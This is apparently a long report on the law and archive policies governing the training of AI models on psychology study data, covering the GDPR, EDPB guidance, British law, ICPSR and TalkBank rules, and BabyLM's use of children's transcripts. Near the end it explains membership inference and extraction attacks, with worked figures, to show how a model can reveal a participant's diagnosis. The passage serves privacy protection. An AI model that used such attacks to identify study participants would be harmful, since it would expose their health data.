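Some researchers may have a legal reason to apply for ethics review. Jordan writes that since 2020, states including Virginia and Colorado have passed privacy laws that require an ethics board or similar body to review research on secondary data. She thinks university boards are poorly equipped to do this because federal rules exempt much of the work and the boards' resources are already stretched.

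Jordan does not name any project that the committee has reviewed, so it is unclear whether anyone has used it. A voluntary committee is also likely to attract developers who were already being careful. The team with Ana's public file would not have to apply.

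## European and British data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to universities and companies whenever they use personal data, even if a company trains a model with its own money. Under the GDPR, the controller is whoever decides why and how to use the data, and processing is almost anything the controller does with them, including storage, sharing and training. The controller needs a legal basis for each purpose. Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since amended its version.

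The regulation gives scientific research special treatment, and much of the argument over AI training is about who qualifies for it. The fullest guide is *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators. The Board adopted the guidelines in April 2026 as a consultation draft and may still change them. The consultation closed on 25 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on guidelines* (2026).

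### Pseudonymised or anonymous?

Under American rules, the test is whether an investigator can readily tell whose data they are. Under the GDPR's broader test, data are personal if the controller or anyone else could identify the person by means "reasonably likely" to be used, allowing for cost, time and technology. Data that fall outside this definition are anonymous, and the regulation does not apply to them.

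A laboratory pseudonymises its file when it replaces each participant's name with a code, such as "participant 47", and keeps the key to the codes separately. The file is still personal data for the laboratory, which has the key. For a long time it was unclear whether the file was also personal data for a recipient without the key.

The EU's Court of Justice addressed this question in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, had invited shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, to comment on the SRB's decisions. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and kept the key. Five people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, sided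 with them, and the SRB challenged that decision in court.

The Court rejected the Supervisor's view that pseudonymised data are personal for everybody. If the coding stops a recipient from identifying anyone, even with the help of other sources, the data are not personal for that recipient. But SRB lost on the duty to inform, which was the subject of the complaint. When a controller collects people's data, it must tell them who will receive the data, and this duty depends on whether the controller itself can identify them. SRB therefore had to mention Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify anybody, a question the Court did not decide. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

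This ruling helps controlled access much more than open data. A laboratory that receives a coded file under a contract, with no other information about the participants, may well hold no personal data. But people who know Ana can download a public file, and they may recognise her record from her age and nationality. The researcher who posts such a file can't call it anonymous just because most people who download it don't know Ana.

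### Research reuse still needs a legal basis

The purpose limitation principle in Article 5(1)(b) requires a controller to collect data for specified purposes and not to use them later in an incompatible way. Further processing for scientific research counts as compatible if the controller adopts the safeguards that Article 89 requires, such as pseudonymising data where the research allows it. The EDPB advises that this rule also covers sharing, so neither the sender nor the recipient has to test compatibility when the recipient will use the data for its own scientific research.

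It is easy to mistake this for permission to reuse data. Compatibility settles only the question of purpose, and the controller still needs a legal basis under Article 6. Three are relevant here:

- **Consent**, which covers only what the person agreed to.
- **A task in the public interest**, which EU or national law must provide for. Public universities often use this basis.
- **Legitimate interest**, which requires the controller to weigh its aims against the interests of the people concerned. Public authorities can't use it for their official tasks.

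A controller can often train a model on study data under the same lawful basis it used for the original study. If that basis was consent, the controller may have to ask participants again or find another basis.

The exception for research also depends on what counts as research, for which the EDPB lists six factors. The work should be methodical, follow the field's ethical standards and be open to checking, normally through publication. Qualified researchers should be free to choose their questions and methods. The work should aim to increase society's knowledge and wellbeing, and it should be capable of adding to scientific knowledge or applying it in a new way. Regulators can presume that work meeting all six is scientific research. If it doesn't meet all six, the controller has to show why it should still count.

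Centaur does well on most of these. It is weakest on ethical standards, which the Board takes to include consent to participate, because nobody has published what the participants in the 160 experiments agreed to.

Companies can qualify too. One of the Board's examples is a start-up that studies bias in generative AI with a university, submits to ethics review and publishes the results, which it may also use commercially. A retailer that analyses its customers' purchases for marketing does not qualify. A company that secretly trains a product on psychology data seems much more like the retailer than the start-up.

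The guidelines also fit awkwardly with open science. A repository's own work can count as research, but the Board expects that such a repository will typically limit access to certain fields and perhaps to qualified researchers. A site that lets anyone download Ana's file has neither limit.

### Consent to a study and consent to processing

Ana agreed to take part in an experiment, but the legal basis for processing her data may be something other than her consent. Research ethics usually requires consent to take part, to protect participants' dignity and integrity, whereas consent to processing is one of several legal bases. A public university may ask people for consent to take part and rely on public interest to process their data. If a study asks for both kinds of consent, the requests can go on one form as long as people can tell them apart.

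The difference matters when Ana changes her mind. If the legal basis was consent, the university must stop using her data and, unless it has another basis for keeping them, delete or anonymise them. Its use of the data before she withdrew remains lawful. If the basis was public interest, her leaving the study does not by itself require the university to stop, though ethics rules or a promise on the form may.

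Consent as a legal basis normally has to be specific. Recital 33, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, relaxes this by letting people consent to certain areas of scientific research when the researchers can't yet state their exact purposes. The EDPB's examples are medical research on cancer and sociological research on crime. Consent to "scientific research" alone is too vague. Ana's form allowed anyone to use her data for anything, so it is probably too broad to serve as consent under the GDPR, even though open repositories need wording like that.

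The Board also wants researchers who rely on broad consent to make up for its vagueness by publishing details of each new project, for example on a website, so that participants can decide whether to withdraw. A university can't publish details of every project that uses a file anyone can download.

Payment also complicates consent. In the Board's view, compensation for lost earnings would not normally make consent less free, but money that forms a significant part of someone's regular income might. That could apply to people who do a lot of studies on Prolific.

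### Diagnoses and political opinions

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing certain sensitive data, including data on health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. It also covers sensitive facts that a controller infers, so a high paranoia score could count as health data even without a diagnosis. Many of the individual survey answers in SocSci210 could also count as sensitive data if the GDPR applied to them.

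One exception is explicit consent, which can cover an area of research. Another applies to data that the person has "manifestly made public". Under the EDPB's strict reading, Ana must have intended, by a clear action, to make the information available to the general public, and a post by somebody else doesn't count. The American exemption has no such condition, so a diagnosis that a researcher posted against Ana's wishes might be exempt from review in the United States but still off limits in Europe.

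The third exception is for research under EU or national law. Section 27 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act allows researchers to process sensitive data without consent if the research requires the data and the researchers' interests substantially outweigh the participants'. State universities usually fall under their own state's law, which tends to have a similar rule. Other countries have different conditions, so a dataset that a German team can lawfully use without new consent may be unavailable to a team elsewhere in the EU.

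### Objection and erasure

Under Article 21, Ana can object to research on her data for reasons connected with her own situation. The controller can refuse if it needs the data for a task in the public interest. Article 17 gives her a right to have the data erased in certain cases, such as after a successful objection, unless erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it.

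Before training, this exception should rarely apply, since a study of 2,000 people can usually do without one person's data. If the laboratory has deleted the key, Ana may have to help it find her record. After training, full erasure may mean retraining the model. The Helmholtz group could retrain Centaur within a week, so it would struggle to show that doing so seriously impaired its research. A developer whose training took months and cost millions would have a better argument. Neither would need to retrain a model that contained no personal data.

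### When a trained model is anonymous

In 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models store no personal data because their parameters hold only statistical relations between word fragments. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December at the Irish regulator's request, the European Data Protection Board did not accept that this is always true.

Under the Opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract data about the people in the training set from the model or obtain such data by asking it questions, even by accident. The assessment must consider all the means the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The developer should document how it chose and cleaned the data, how it trained the model and which attacks the model withstood. A model that anyone can download needs tougher testing than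 one on an internal server.

The Opinion sets no numerical threshold, but the published checks on Centaur do not meet its standard because the group did not test whether the model memorised individual sessions.

The Board also explained how a developer can rely on legitimate interest. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. Training on personal data must be necessary, which means that no less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose. If group percentages like those in SubPOP would be enough, a developer would find it hard to justify using individual answers. Finally, the developer must weigh its interest against those of the people concerned, including what they could reasonably expect. Someone who joined a memory study in 2012 could hardly have expected their data to be used to train a language model. Safeguards can change the outcome, for example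 if people can opt out before training without giving a reason, but they must go beyond what the GDPR already requires.

If a developer trained a model on data that it had processed unlawfully, the consequences depend on what is left in the model and who uses it:

- If personal data remain and the same developer uses the model, regulators have to judge case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful.
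- If personal data remain and another organisation uses the model, that organisation should have made appropriate checks on how the developer built it.
- If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the original breach does not carry over.

The last rule is generous to developers, because a company could break the law when training a model, make the model anonymous and then let others use it freely. Regulators can still fine the company for the breach, and in some cases can order it to delete the dataset or even the model.

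The Opinion leaves out sensitive data and the compatibility of purposes, which are the two most important issues for a dataset with diagnoses.

### One dataset, two recipients

Suppose a university in Bremen ran the earlier study of learning and depression, with Ana among its 2,000 participants. Each record contains a code and the participant's choices, age, nationality and any diagnosis, and the university keeps the key linking codes to participants. The university asked for explicit consent to "research on learning and mental health" on a form that did not mention AI.

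A university in Jena asks for the file to train a model that predicts how people with depression learn, and plans to publish the weights. This is almost certainly scientific research, so Bremen can share the file without testing whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one. It can probably rely on the participants' consent, since the project is within the area of research they agreed to, or otherwise on its state's research law. It should tell participants about the transfer and have Jena sign a contract that forbids re-identifying them.

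Whether Jena receives personal data depends on what is in the file. In most such studies, Ana would be the only participant with her age, nationality and diagnosis. If Bremen removed nationality and gave ages in ten-year bands, about 2,000 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 20 other participants would match her. Jena could then argue much more convincingly that it cannot identify anyone. If it cannot, the GDPR does not apply to its training.

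Publishing the model's weights is riskier. If the model can reproduce Ana's record, people who recognise her may see it. German federal law generally forbids researchers from publishing personal data without consent, except in work on contemporary history, and many state laws have similar rules. Before releasing the weights, Jena therefore needs to test whether the model reveals personal data.

Next, a company asks Bremen for the same file to train an app that detects signs of depression. The company will not publish its methods or results, so this probably isn't scientific research. Bremen therefore has to test whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one. The transfer would probably fail that test because the participants joined an academic study, the data include diagnoses, and the app could affect people's lives. The exception for research would not cover the diagnoses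 either, so the realistic option is to get new explicit consent.

The company may reply that it can't identify anyone, and after *EDPS v SRB* the data could fall outside the definition of personal data in the company's hands. But Bremen still has the key, so on the better reading Bremen is disclosing personal data and needs a legal basis to do so.

But the company may not need the file. If Jena's model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't stop the company from downloading it and building the app on it, so the regulation protects Ana's record much better than it controls what others build from that record.

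| Point | How settled is it? |
|---|---|
| The coded file is personal data for Bremen | Settled |
| Jena's academic reuse is compatible with the original purpose | Settled, with safeguards |
| The file may not be personal data for a recipient | Settled in principle; each case depends on the facts |
| Bremen needs a legal basis to send data that the recipient can't link to anyone | Probable, but the 2025 ruling concerned only the duty to inform |
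| Training a private product is not scientific research | Unsettled; EU lawmakers are debating it |
| An anonymous model is free of any earlier breach | The Board's opinion, which does not bind courts |

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Its amendments to the GDPR are still a proposal. Its amendments to the AI Act are a separate law, in force since 27 July 2026 according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). That law does not change the GDPR's research provisions.

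The biggest change for research would be a definition of scientific research. Wyber (2026) points out in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* that EU law has never had one in its operative provisions. Wolters Kluwer's *Mission without definition no more?* mentions a dispute over whether LAION, a German non-profit that compiles datasets for AI training, does scientific research.

The Commission's definition covers research that supports innovation, including "technological development and demonstration". The research must contribute to scientific knowledge or apply it in new ways, aim to increase general knowledge and wellbeing, and follow ethical standards. It may also serve a commercial interest. The definition's wording closely follows part of the Board's list but leaves out independence and openness to checking. A company that kept its results secret would therefore qualify more easily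 under the Commission's definition than under the Board's guidelines.

The definition does not mention AI. According to Wyber, some members of the European Parliament want to state that developing and training AI can be scientific research if it meets the general conditions, while others, on the far left and far right, want to exclude it. The two members leading the work have also proposed opposing definitions, with Aura Salla's following the OECD's definition of research and development and Marina Kaljurand's limiting research to autonomous work in the public interest. Some members would rather have no definition because they fear one would weaken data protection. Wyber, who writes on behalf of researchers and libraries, replies that without one, regulators and courts would have to keep deciding case by case what counts as research.

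The EU's member states, negotiating through the Council of the EU, agreed their position on 21 October 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, they want to keep the present definition of personal data, which the Commission had proposed narrowing. They would add standards for pseudonymisation, and safeguards under which developers could use sensitive data to train AI. The Council's June draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also dealt with recipients who pass coded data to someone who can identify the people in it. Jena would be in that position if its published model leaked such data.

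The Council's position on research is harder to determine. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise had apparently dropped the definition. It seems to have returned. On 27 November, Science Europe's *Position Statement Digital Omnibus* welcomed the progress in the Council's text and asked for further changes to the definition. Science Europe, which represents research organisations, wants research to be defined by how people carry it out rather than by whether it leads to innovation.

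Critics think the Council has conceded too much. Rudl (2026) writes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection") that its position would open personal data to AI training, often at the expense of privacy.

The Council and Parliament can't start negotiating until Parliament has its own position. In December the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had paused its talks because its largest party group was split. Until the institutions agree, the current GDPR applies.

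### Britain has already changed its law

The explanatory notes to the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* present its changes to the rules on research as clarifications. Commercial research can benefit from the special research provisions, and organisations can ask for broad consent to areas of scientific research.

The Act defines scientific research as any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether or not it is commercial and whoever pays for it. Technological development qualifies if it meets the same test. A company therefore no longer has to argue that a profit motive is acceptable, which is part of what EU lawmakers are still debating. It still has to show that training its product is scientific, and the Act does not specifically address AI training.

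Consent to an area of research is valid in Britain if the researchers can't fully identify their purposes when they ask, and if asking in this way fits recognised ethical standards in the field. Where the purposes allow, people must also be able to agree to only part of the research. The EU has only a recital on this, which helps courts interpret the GDPR but is not a rule. The new British provision would probably not make consent given on Ana's 2022 form valid, since "any use by anyone" is not an area of research.

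Data that include diagnoses remain harder to use, because researchers in Britain who rely on the research exception for health data, rather than explicit consent, must also show that their work is in the public interest. The Act therefore helps a company that wants to train a commercial model on data about gambles more than one that wants to use Bremen's file.

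## Archives that treat model training as redistribution

Data archives can set stricter conditions than the law does, because researchers usually must accept a contract before downloading data. ICPSR, the social science archive at the University of Michigan, adopted a policy on language models in December 2024, and several long-running studies have since adapted it for their own data.

### A service that keeps the data has received a copy

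ICPSR's bylaws forbid members to pass its data to other people or institutions without written permission. If a researcher pastes a survey file into a chatbot and the company running it keeps what users submit, the company now has a copy of the file. ICPSR (2024) counts this as redistribution, just as emailing the company the file would be. The company might then use its copy to train a model or for other purposes.

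The policy sorts language models into three types:

- **Type 1** models keep what users submit, for training or any other purpose. Researchers may not give them any ICPSR data.
- **Type 2** models run under an institution's licence whose terms forbid keeping user data, such as the University of Michigan's Maizey. With permission, researchers may give them public-use data, which ICPSR distributes without a security plan.
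- **Type 3** models meet the same terms and also run on a secure network with no internet access. With permission, researchers may give them restricted data too.

Permission comes with the condition that nobody uses the model to make connections that would help to identify participants.

The examples show that the types describe services rather than models. ICPSR lists Llama under Type 1, but a copy of Llama on an offline computer sends nothing to Meta. ICPSR's separate redistribution policy lists Microsoft Copilot among the services that keep data, but one study that adopted the three types puts its university's enterprise version under Type 2. A researcher therefore has to check the contract for the exact product. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Muir and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI and found that they varied substantially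 in strictness.

ICPSR's ban on redistribution also protects the archive's investment. ICPSR's members pay to clean and document many of the datasets. When someone asks to redistribute one, the archive considers whether the new product would benefit members and whether ICPSR would receive satisfactory payment. Its published criteria do not include what study participants agreed to. The ban still gives participants some protection, but ICPSR could exempt a company from it without asking them.

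The two ICPSR policies also conflict over datasets that researchers publish themselves through ICPSR. The language model policy covers these datasets, but the redistribution policy exempts them. Anyone who wants to use one should check the licence on the study's page and, if in doubt, ask.

### How the Qualitative Data Repository differs

The Qualitative Data Repository at Syracuse University holds material such as interview transcripts. The three groups in its *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Large Language Models (LLMs)* look similar to the three types, as might be expected, since ICPSR credits Sebastian Karcher, also at Syracuse, with devising those types.

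| Kind of tool | ICPSR | Qualitative Data Repository |
|---|---|---|
| Online service that may keep or reuse submissions | No data | No data |
| Online service that has promised not to keep them | Public-use data, with permission | Standard-access data |
| Model with no outside connection | Public-use and restricted data, with permission | Any data the researcher may already download |

The main difference is that ICPSR wants researchers to ask first, whereas the Qualitative Data Repository lets them proceed if they follow the rules. The repository treats an offline model like any other analysis software, though people applying for controlled data must describe how they will set up the model. Its middle group is also wider than ICPSR's because it includes services that researchers pay for directly.

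The repository admits that nobody can directly verify what companies do with submitted data. For standard-access data, it accepts their promises because researchers already place the same trust in companies when they use cloud storage. This seems reasonable, although interviews can reveal far more about a person than most survey answers. Some universities run their own AI services, and the repository decides case by case whether researchers may use restricted data with them.

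### Studies with their own rules

Several American studies that follow the same people for years tightened their terms in early 2026. MIDUS, which studies health and wellbeing in midlife, changed its conditions on 16 March. According to MIDUS's *Data Access*, users now agree not to upload data to public AI platforms that process data externally and do not guarantee confidentiality or deletion. They also may not redistribute the data or use them commercially.

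The National Social Life, Health and Aging Project (NSHAP), a study of older Americans, sent its users a memo on 1 April. NSHAP's *AI Policy Statement* (2026) bans uploads to public platforms. NSHAP reviews requests case by case if users want to use public data with an institution's licensed service, or any data with an isolated model.

Two other studies go much further. The Health and Retirement Study (HRS), which surveys Americans over 50, introduced an AI policy when it revised its conditions in February (HRS, 2026). Add Health, which has followed a group of Americans since they were teenagers in the 1990s, has a nearly identical policy. Its *Conditions of Use* forbid researchers to use language models or any other AI tools to manage, process or analyse its data, including the public-use files.

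The reasoning behind this ban is weak. Both studies argue that any use of a language model breaks their agreements because those agreements forbid redistribution. Yet both state that models of Types 2 and 3 do not redistribute anything. Most of their other reasons, such as the absence of language models in their secure computing facilities, concern restricted data. For public files on an offline computer, HRS says only that it is not currently accepting requests. A temporary ban may be sensible while the staff work out a policy, but it does not follow from the rule on redistribution.

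HRS's *AI and LLM Use Policy* (2026) is more helpful on everyday questions. Researchers may ask a chatbot to write analysis code, and may show it summary statistics or the coefficients of a fitted model, as long as they upload no individual records. They must also keep the data away from code editors that automatically index every file in a folder. Such an editor could send the data to a company without the researcher realising it.

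ICPSR's April 2026 notice, *Using AI with MIDUS, NSHAP, Add Health and Other NACDA-hosted Data*, presents the studies' policies as consistent with its own. The MIDUS and NSHAP policies are, but Add Health would not consider letting someone analyse a public-use file with an isolated model, whereas ICPSR would.

### Britain's rule on online tools

The UK Data Service distributes most of its data under an End User Licence. Clause 5 requires users to "abstain from using any Online Data Tools" without explicit written permission. The definition covers any software that runs over the internet or in the cloud and processes, analyses or generates data, whether or not it uses AI, so an online spreadsheet would count.

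The UK Data Service's *Research data handling and security guide for users* (2026), updated in July, gives two reasons for the clause. Users promise to delete the data when their project ends, which they can't do once a copy is on someone else's server. Some vendors' terms also allow them to train future models on the data users submit. The service says it frequently grants permission for low-risk uses with suitable safeguards, but researchers need written confirmation even for an enterprise product whose vendor promises to keep nothing.

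It is less clear how the rule applies to a study's documentation. In March 2026 a researcher asked the staff of Understanding Society, a large British household survey, whether she could show questionnaires and user guides to an AI coding tool (Broome, *Use of AI*, 2026). They replied that the clause did not apply to already public documents. The July guide, however, warns that uploading questionnaires and other documentation to unapproved tools can permanently compromise copyright.

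Tools that run entirely on the researcher's own device do not count as Online Data Tools. The licence's other conditions still apply to them.

### TalkBank: algorithms but not models

TalkBank, an archive of recorded speech at Carnegie Mellon University, has rules about what data can go into a model and where researchers may send it. The archive includes recordings of people with aphasia or dementia, and CHILDES, a collection of conversations between young children and adults.

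TalkBank uses a non-commercial, share-alike Creative Commons licence unless a collection has other terms. According to TalkBank's current ground rules, this licence "precludes the incorporation of the data in commercial products", such as ChatGPT. Registered companies can get access to the data to develop algorithms, but "the data themselves cannot be included in models". Researchers may send data to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or similar services only after switching off the setting that lets the company keep them.

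The distinction between an algorithm and a model is unclear. An older version of TalkBank's rules gave speech recognition and clinical assessment as examples of algorithms that companies could develop. A modern speech recogniser is a model whose parameters come from recordings, so a rule that lets companies build one but not include data in models can be read in two ways. It might allow training on the recordings as long as nobody can recover them from the result, which is roughly the Speech Accessibility Project's position, or it might allow using them only for testing. The current version no longer includes the examples, so a company should ask TalkBank.

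The licence may also be a weaker barrier than TalkBank suggests, since Creative Commons holds that training often needs no permission. TalkBank chose it with the participants in mind. Its founder explained in *CC licenses* (MacWhinney, 2012) that he didn't want people to find that a company was "making money" from recordings of their children or parents "without properly asking them", though a licence can't ensure that anyone asks the families.

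### Children's speech in the BabyLM challenge

Children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while developers train large language models on trillions. Since 2023, an annual research competition called BabyLM has invited entrants to train models on no more than 100 million words, to learn how children learn language from so few words and how to train models more efficiently.

The BabyLM organisers supply a ready-made training text. For the second challenge, they included all the English conversations in CHILDES, which raised its share of the text from 5% to 29%, or about 29 million words. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) states that these include the children's own words, although its table labels the source "child-directed speech". The 2026 call for papers still uses that label. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study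 infant syntax* (2026) notes that a significant proportion of CHILDES is speech by children.

The organisers did this with TalkBank's knowledge. Hu and colleagues thank MacWhinney for telling them about the additional CHILDES data. The licence also allows people to share transcripts non-commercially, and TalkBank's requirement to get permission before reposting material on the web applies to audio and video. An earlier project, *How poor is the stimulus* (2023), relied on the same licence when it trained models on CHILDES and posted the text on GitHub with a note that it was not for commercial use.

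Reposting removes one safeguard. TalkBank lets anyone use CHILDES but asks them to register with an email address. The BabyLM organisers put their text on the Open Science Framework, and later on Hugging Face, for public download. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) lists the sources of the current version, including 28.4 million words from CHILDES, but not the licence of each source. Someone who downloads the collection could easily miss that more than a quarter of it is for non-commercial use only.

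The challenge also spreads models trained on the text. Entrants must upload their finished model to Hugging Face, along with copies saved during training. For the main competition, they save a copy after every million words up to 10 million, every 10 million up to 100 million, and every 100 million up to a billion, making 28 versions of each model. Training can reach a billion words because entrants may train a model on the same text about ten times. If a family withdrew its transcripts, the organisers could remove them from the next edition, but they could not retrain every model entrants had already published.

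At least one such model has an MIT licence, which allows anyone to sell it. FriendliAI, a company that hosts AI models for customers, lists the model, which was trained on the English, Dutch and Chinese collections from a related project, BabyBabelLM. On Creative Commons' cautious reading, that licence would conflict with the terms of CHILDES. It may still be lawful, but a company making money from a model trained on children's conversations is very close to what MacWhinney wanted to prevent.

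Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues (2025) were more careful about licences than most when they compiled *BabyBabelLM*, a collection of text in 45 languages that started from CHILDES for most of them. They checked that each source's licence allowed academic research, contacted the rights holders when they could not find a licence, and recorded the licence of each document. In a few cases they found neither a licence nor anyone to ask, and they released the text anyway under a non-commercial licence that they had no clear right to grant. Their section on licensing and ethics does not discuss what parents agreed to.

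A newer dataset shows that stricter access is practical. *CHILDES-Aligned Derived Corpus* (Zheng and Hasegawa-Johnson, 2026) offers 413 hours of children's speech from CHILDES, cut into 501,880 clips. Its maintainers review each access request on Hugging Face by hand, and users must agree to use the data only for non-commercial research and to follow TalkBank's ground rules. People are easier to recognise from their voices than from transcripts, so it makes some sense to restrict recordings more tightly. But the BabyLM organisers could have used a similar request page without shutting out many serious entrants.

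### What could the families have expected?

Researchers who contribute recordings to TalkBank sign a form guaranteeing that participants consented to having their data "available to researchers". The form also permits TalkBank to pass copies to "scholars and other responsible parties". Contributors can add restrictions but agree not to hold TalkBank responsible for enforcing them.

BabyLM fits this consent fairly well. Its organisers are researchers who want to understand how children learn language, and most of these families agreed to the recordings for that reason. A parent who signed up for a language study would probably be less surprised by BabyLM than a volunteer in a gambling experiment would be by Centaur.

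Public release is harder to reconcile with the form, because people don't have to be scholars or be responsible to download the text. TalkBank notes in its code of ethics that participants often assume the people analysing their conversations are researchers who don't know them. The code requires users who recognise a participant to stop their analysis unless that person has given them permission, but people can download the BabyLM text without agreeing to this rule.

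Expectations are harder to judge because the data is old. According to the code, researchers collected some recordings before ethics boards existed, and its account of the archive's record begins in 1984. A child who was two that year is now about 44, and their parents can't have had language models in mind.

TalkBank tells users they need no further ethics approval because a board at the contributor's institution has already reviewed the data. This fits American rules on reuse, but the board was reviewing a language study, not a public training set.

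### Training on a private computer and publishing the weights

Most of these rules govern what researchers send to a service. Suppose three researchers download the same public-use survey from ICPSR. The first pastes it into a free chatbot. The second gets permission to analyse it with a university's licensed service. The third gets permission to fine-tune Llama on an offline computer, then posts the new weights for anyone to download.

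The first researcher has clearly broken the rules, even if nobody at the company looks at the file. The third researcher may have exposed the participants' data to far more people, since anyone with the weights can try to extract records from them. ICPSR's policy does not address publishing weights, and neither do most of the other policies.

| Archive or study | Training on an offline computer | Publishing the weights |
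|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | Possible with permission | No specific rule |
| Qualitative Data Repository | Allowed | No specific rule |
| MIDUS | Outside the ban on public AI platforms | No specific rule, but no redistribution or commercial use of the data |
| NSHAP | Case by case | No specific rule |
| HRS and Add Health | Apparently forbidden | No specific rule |
| UK Data Service | Outside the ban on online tools | No specific rule, but outputs need disclosure checks |
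| TalkBank | Allowed for non-commercial research | No specific rule for academics; companies may not include data in models |

ICPSR's reasoning suggests that if redistribution means giving someone a copy, publishing a model's weights is redistribution when people can recover records from them. Otherwise, it resembles publishing regression results. The researcher would therefore have to test for memorisation before releasing the model. The Qualitative Data Repository's wording suggests a stricter rule. It objects to online services partly because they may incorporate data into future models, which it calls "impermissible re-dissemination". Taken literally, that would cover any published model trained on its data, however little of the data could be recovered from it. But the repository was writing about companies' services and also compares offline models to ordinary software, so it may not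 have intended this.

The UK Data Service designed its detailed rules on outputs for tables and conventional statistics. For example, published tables must not include figures based on only one or two people, and nobody should be able to identify a participant from a model. Researchers may report test statistics only if the model has enough degrees of freedom, which in an ordinary regression is the number of observations minus the number of fitted parameters. A regression with 12 parameters and 2,000 people has 1,988 degrees of freedom. Centaur's added tables contain roughly 100 million parameters, and Psych-101 has fewer than 11 million choices, so the same subtraction gives a negative number. The check therefore doesn't help researchers judge whether a language model is safe to release.

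The service also requires users to delete the data and any derived datasets when a project ends. The guide does not mention trained weights, so it is unclear whether they count as a derived dataset, which the researcher must delete, or as an output, which the researcher may keep and publish after the usual checks.

HRS and Add Health come closest to banning local training, since they forbid researchers to process individual records with any AI tool. Neither defines "AI tool", so it is unclear whether social scientists, who have used machine learning for years, now have to stop. HRS also lets researchers share a fitted model's coefficients with a chatbot, and a language model's weights are also coefficients, though there are far more of them.

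Even clear rules are hard to enforce. The Qualitative Data Repository concedes that "monitoring the use of data in certain online AI systems is difficult" and relies mainly on clear communication, good faith and professional norms. It can suspend a researcher's access or raise the matter with the researcher's university. The UK Data Service can also inspect where people store its data and take legal action, but an inspection is unlikely to reveal what someone typed into a chatbot earlier.

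Archives could find published weights much more easily, with a web search, because researchers usually name their training data when they release a model. Yet few of the archives' rules cover publishing weights, and most cover the activity they can hardly observe.

### Where psychologists deposit openly

When psychologists post data in general repositories such as the Open Science Framework, Dryad and Zenodo, none of these contracts protects it, and reuse depends mostly on the licence. Dryad publishes datasets under CC0. Zenodo suggests an attribution licence but offers others, and the Open Science Framework lets depositors choose a licence or post without one. Neither CC0 nor the standard attribution licence mentions AI training, so both leave a developer free under copyright to train on the data.

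Some developers check licences. The Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text for training language models, includes CC0, attribution and share-alike material but excludes anything with a non-commercial or no-derivatives condition, according to The Decoder. Psychologists who choose an open licence therefore make their files more attractive to careful developers. The Common Pile's developers also acknowledged that some material may carry the wrong licence because somebody reposted it under looser terms. The CHILDES transcripts in the BabyLM text could be mislabelled in this way if someone reposted them without the original conditions.

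A repository can add its own terms. The University of Delaware's *UD Dataverse Use Policies* forbid training AI on "illegitimately harvested" data from its repository and ban scraping. These rules seem aimed at how people collect the data, so someone who downloads a file in the normal way can probably train on it if the licence allows.

A depositor who objects to commercial training can choose a non-commercial licence, which would have kept a file out of the Common Pile, or use an archive that makes users sign a contract. Either choice makes the data less convenient for other psychologists to use and goes against *Psychological Science*'s preference for CC0.

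## NIH and UK Biobank rules for trained models

Few archives have a rule on publishing a model's weights, but two major sources of health data do. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, treats some models as a form of the data they were trained on and has paused sharing of those models. UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on about half a million British volunteers, lets researchers share a model if nobody can use it to recover or imitate those data. The choice between these approaches depends partly on how much a model reveals about the people in its training data.

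### How a model can give someone away

Suppose Ana took part in a study of people with depression, and a team fine-tuned a language model on the records. If the model has memorised her record, an outsider can exploit this through extraction or membership inference. In extraction, the outsider gets the model to output part of the record, for example by typing the start of Ana's session and letting the model continue. In membership inference, the outsider uses the model's output to decide whether her record was in the training data.

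An attacker normally needs some of Ana's data to use membership inference, which can show whether she was in this study. Because everyone in the study had depression, learning that she was in it also reveals her diagnosis.

The simplest attack uses the penalty from training, −ln p. Suppose an attacker knows 100 of Ana's choices, and the model's average penalty on them is 0.40, when 0.44 is typical for people outside the training data. Her choices may have been in the training data, or she may just be predictable. A better-equipped attacker also trains a similar model without her data. If that model's average penalty on her choices is 0.44, the first model assigns her whole session a probability about 55 times as high, since e^(100 × 0.04) ≈ 55. This is stronger evidence that she was in the training data, although two models can also differ by chance.

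How much an attacker learns depends on whom they suspect. Take an attack that catches 40.2% of the people in the training data and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else:

| People checked | In the training data | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Chance that a flagged person was in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 201 | 25 | 89% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 40 | 495 | 7.5% |

An insurer screening thousands of applicants would mostly get false alarms, but a colleague who already thought there was about a 50% chance that Ana took part would end up nearly certain.

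This matters for controlled data, where the model may be all that outsiders can get, but it doesn't matter much for Centaur, because anyone can download most of Psych-101.

### Tests on tables and hospital records

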